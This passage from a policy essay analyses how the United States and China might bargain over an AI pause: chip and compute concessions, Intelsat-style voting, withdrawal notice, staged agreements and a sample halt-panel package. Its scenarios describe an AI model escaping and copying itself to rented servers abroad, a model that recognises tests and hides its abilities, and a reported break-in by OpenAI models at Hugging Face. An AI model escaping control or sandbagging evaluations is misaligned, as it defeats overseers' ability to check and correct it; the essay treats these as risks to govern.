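China most obviously wants access to chips. Access would ease its fear of permanent second place, but it would also shorten the American lead and leave China with more computing power if the treaty collapsed. An American offer of chips would not be very credible either. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that chips the United States had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching buyers there, and Washington tightened its chip controls again just before the Shenzhen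 summit.

The United States could instead offer computing time in supervised data centres. MIRI suggests this as an inducement for countries outside its proposed agreement, along with technical help and a share of the monitoring costs. Inspectors could see how customers used the chips, so the United States would give up less protection than if it exported them. But it could also cut off a customer during an unrelated dispute. A small country might accept that risk, while China would probably see it as another form of dependence.

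Sharing models gives the lagging power some of the benefits of frontier AI without letting it train frontier models itself. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule under which chips would not run a new model until its developer had shared it with the other side. They think this would need a trusted third party to hold the model in escrow. Sharing would weaken protection mainly by giving more people a powerful model to misuse.

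Trade concessions sacrifice the least protection because they give neither side new AI capabilities. The Shenzhen talks covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions, according to BigGo Finance. The earlier rough estimate that a one-year delay would cost the American economy $300 billion a year implies a cost of about $25 billion a year for a one-month delay. Tariff cuts could therefore plausibly compensate for a short halt, but not for one of several years. Because they are easy to reverse, they suit yearly instalments better than a single payment for a permanent right.

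China could also offer the United States concessions, such as guaranteeing supplies of rare earths, opening its data centres to inspectors first, or stopping its companies from distilling American models. The promise on distillation may be the most useful, because China would then catch up more slowly during a halt. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that even without this promise, China would slow down somewhat once it had no newer American models to copy. *The Scramble*, an essay on how a president might negotiate a slowdown in a crisis, guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped.

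Some analysts would combine payment with threats. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to stay in second place permanently, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle it. A threat would make refusal more painful, but it would not change the terms China objected to. A treaty might also need to let China partly catch up.

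### Seats, votes and the example of Intelsat

Granting a permanent council seat with a veto would sacrifice the most protection, because the veto would shield both leading programs, just as the Security Council veto does. A seat without a veto would still let a state help choose the experts, set the budget and decide on renewals.

Weighted votes are a more flexible way to guarantee influence. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines a body that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen types of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States could block these decisions but not pass them alone. If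 members had not agreed on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, after 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, enough to pass these decisions with the United States, so Europe could delay them but not block them forever.

This concession reassures a leading country that fears being outvoted much better than it reassures a lagging country that fears being powerless. If an AI council used the same rule to order halts, the United States could protect its own program and, with a few allies, stop China's, so China would have little reason to join. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival system in 1971.

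Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat as a model for building advanced AI jointly, not for stopping it. The proposal would give other countries influence over a small number of decisions while the United States handled daily affairs. Intelsat never asked the United States, its largest member, to stop anything. Intelsat's history shows that the United States will share control of a valuable technology when it benefits from partners, but not that it would accept a rival's order to halt.

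The timing of the bargain may be a more useful precedent for AI than the voting formula. The allies accepted American dominance in 1964 because the founding agreement was only interim and committed everyone to negotiate a permanent one. Under the permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, no member could hold more than 40% of the votes. China might accept terms that favoured the United States for a few years if the treaty fixed a date for equality. But Forethought notes that everyone in the 1960s expected the American technological advantage to shrink. If Washington expected its AI lead to grow, it would have less reason to give up future influence for a quick agreement.

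### Notice to leave

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training compute. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a site to house them. Finke assumes that one large American data centre could provide about that much computing power. The fastest construction plan for a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but one developer has already finished a frontier facility in about four. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the site opened. In a sample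 of 86 international agreements, about 28% of the notice periods are four months or shorter.

The calculation holds only if intelligence agencies notice the construction immediately. If they took two months to find the site, the newcomer could train without limits for two months before the signatory was free to do the same. Finke also notes that faster construction would change the answer. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

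Making it easy to leave the agreement would address the fear of permanent submission. It would help the leader more, because the leader could resume from a stronger position. If a rival started cheating at full speed on the day the United States gave notice, a four-month notice period would reduce a seven-month US lead to about three months, whereas the 12-month period in the MIRI draft would erase it. But a short notice period would also make it easier for either side to abandon a halt when it is most needed. Requiring a state to cite extraordinary events would do little to prevent withdrawal, because the state judges for itself whether they have occurred. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

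Finke warns that with a fixed end date, developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race. *AI Breakout Time* borrows a possible remedy from the Iran nuclear deal, which limited equipment and material so that Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. If a treaty similarly limited each country's chips, a state that left would take longer to become dangerous, and the others could let it leave more quickly.

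### Agreeing in stages

The MIRI draft's Appendix C describes a six-stage path that Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and announce major training runs in advance.
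3. They negotiate binding limits and test the methods for checking chips on each other.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it under continued supervision.

The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, although they have not made the first-stage promise on cyberattacks. The think tank IFP recommends using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification, which would take them a little further.

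Introducing an agreement in stages addresses each government's fear of giving something up first. China would probably give up more through the early disclosures, because it keeps more of its AI infrastructure secret, while the United States would give up more under the binding limits. The Soviet Union rejected a similar order in the Baruch Plan, so Beijing would want some American concession early on. The main drawback of staging is that it delays protection. No government would have a veto over a foreign program before the fourth stage, and governments could stop at the second, with better information but no way to halt a foreign program.

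According to Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests for an AI pause, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China and then everyone else. *The Scramble* describes a much faster scenario, with two to four weeks of emergency talks, a rough deal lasting about three months, and then a durable agreement. The rough deal would rely on spies, satellites and inspectors, because governments would not have time to learn to trust new technical tools.

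### One possible package

Several of these concessions work better together. An agreement between the United States and China might say:

- Either government may order a 30-day halt to large training runs and automated AI research in both countries, up to twice a year.
- It must give its evidence to a panel within three days. The panel has three American experts, three Chinese experts and three from other countries whom both governments accept.
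- If six of the nine experts find a danger on an agreed list, the halt continues for 60 days. They may renew it once. Halts that the panel extends do not count towards the quota.
- Existing models keep running for ordinary customers and for military systems already in use, but not for AI research.
- During an extension, the country whose program caused it gives the other paid access to its best released model.
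- The agreement lasts five years, with four months' notice to leave. Giving notice does not end a halt.

Neither country's experts could extend or end a halt on their own. This is still a foreign veto, though a limited one, because three Chinese experts and all three outsiders could together keep American companies idle for up to 150 days.

**A real warning sign in the leader's model.** Suppose an American model under test escapes and copies itself to rented servers abroad. China calls a halt, which Washington cannot block. The panel confirms the escape and extends the halt while engineers look for the cause. China also loses development time but gets access to a better model.

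The package would handle this fairly well if China learned of the escape. But the company would know first and might describe the escape as a minor fault. The halt also would not recover copies already running elsewhere. If repairs took more than 150 days, only the American government could keep its own companies from restarting. American courts might not enforce the halt unless Congress had already approved such orders.

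In one scenario, China is behind and uses thin evidence as a pretext to call a halt a week before an American company begins an important training run. Chinese companies must stop too. The panel does not reach six votes, so the halt lapses after 30 days, and China has used half its quota for the year. If everyone obeyed, the American lead would still be seven months. If China secretly kept working at half speed, it would gain about two weeks.

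A false alarm would probably be tolerable in an ordinary year, but much less so near the end of a race. In Gan's model, the last half of the progress towards AI that surpasses human scientists takes about three months, so a false alarm could take up a third of the decisive period. The United States might then disobey, and nothing in the package could force it to comply.

Suppose an American model behaves well in every test, but some researchers suspect that it recognises the tests and hides its abilities. The Chinese experts and two outsiders think this is dangerous. The American experts and one outsider think the signs come from a badly designed test. The vote is five to four, so the halt lapses.

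The package fails worst here because the outcome depends on the voting rule when the evidence is inconclusive. With a threshold of five votes, the same disagreement would have kept the program idle for another two months. A better compromise might let training resume at a reduced scale, on chips that block further progress unless the model takes a new test at regular intervals. This would help only if the new tests were harder to recognise as tests than the old ones.

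None of this would persuade a leader that sees little danger. In the earlier example, a leader that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% would want a further benefit worth at least 0.08, even if the package prevented every wrongful halt. An American president who calls the danger a hoax would need a still larger benefit.

### Whether an accident would do more

Many people expect that only a serious accident will change governments' minds. In the same example, an accident that raised the leader's estimate of the risk from 10% to 20% would reduce the value of racing by 0.12, more than the missing 0.08. One of the futures imagined in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* illustrates the idea, though it is not evidence for it. An AI system escapes, the world manages to delete every copy, and frightened governments agree to restrict training.

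The events of 2026 give it some support. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed at the summit to set up the incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications. But the break-in did not start the talks, since Beijing had already announced an AI dialogue in May, and Trump still dismissed the danger the day after the summit.

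Older accidents and crises also produced agreements, though modest ones. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to warn one another of accidents that could affect other countries, but it doesn't let any state shut down another's reactors. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably helped produce the test-ban treaty of the following summer. Yet even after coming close to nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a few foreign inspections a year. In both cases, fear made governments cooperate quickly, but only on measures that required them to give up little control.

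Warnings alone can have a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues point out that 28 countries signed a declaration in 2023 on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, after expert warnings and without any disaster. However, the declaration did not require any signatory to stop anything.

Tan doubts that an accident would slow a race. Because the harm from a disaster cancels out in Tan's model, an accident slows the race only if it changes what the winner or loser receives, for example through heavy liability. If a state believes it is safer than its rival, an accident makes it race faster, because the rival's victory now looks more frightening. The response would therefore depend heavily on who was blamed. If a Chinese model caused a disaster, many Americans would probably conclude that China should stop and the United States should stay ahead. An accident in an American laboratory might do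 more to bring about a mutual halt, because the United States, as the leader, would have to doubt its own program.

On this evidence, a major accident would probably do more than any concession to make the two governments negotiate, but it would not by itself make them accept a foreign veto. The package above needs tests and experts that both sides already trust, and after an accident the governments could not create either in the four weeks that *The Scramble* allows for a first deal. They could more easily agree to stop their largest training runs together for three months and use satellites and inspectors to check each other's compliance.
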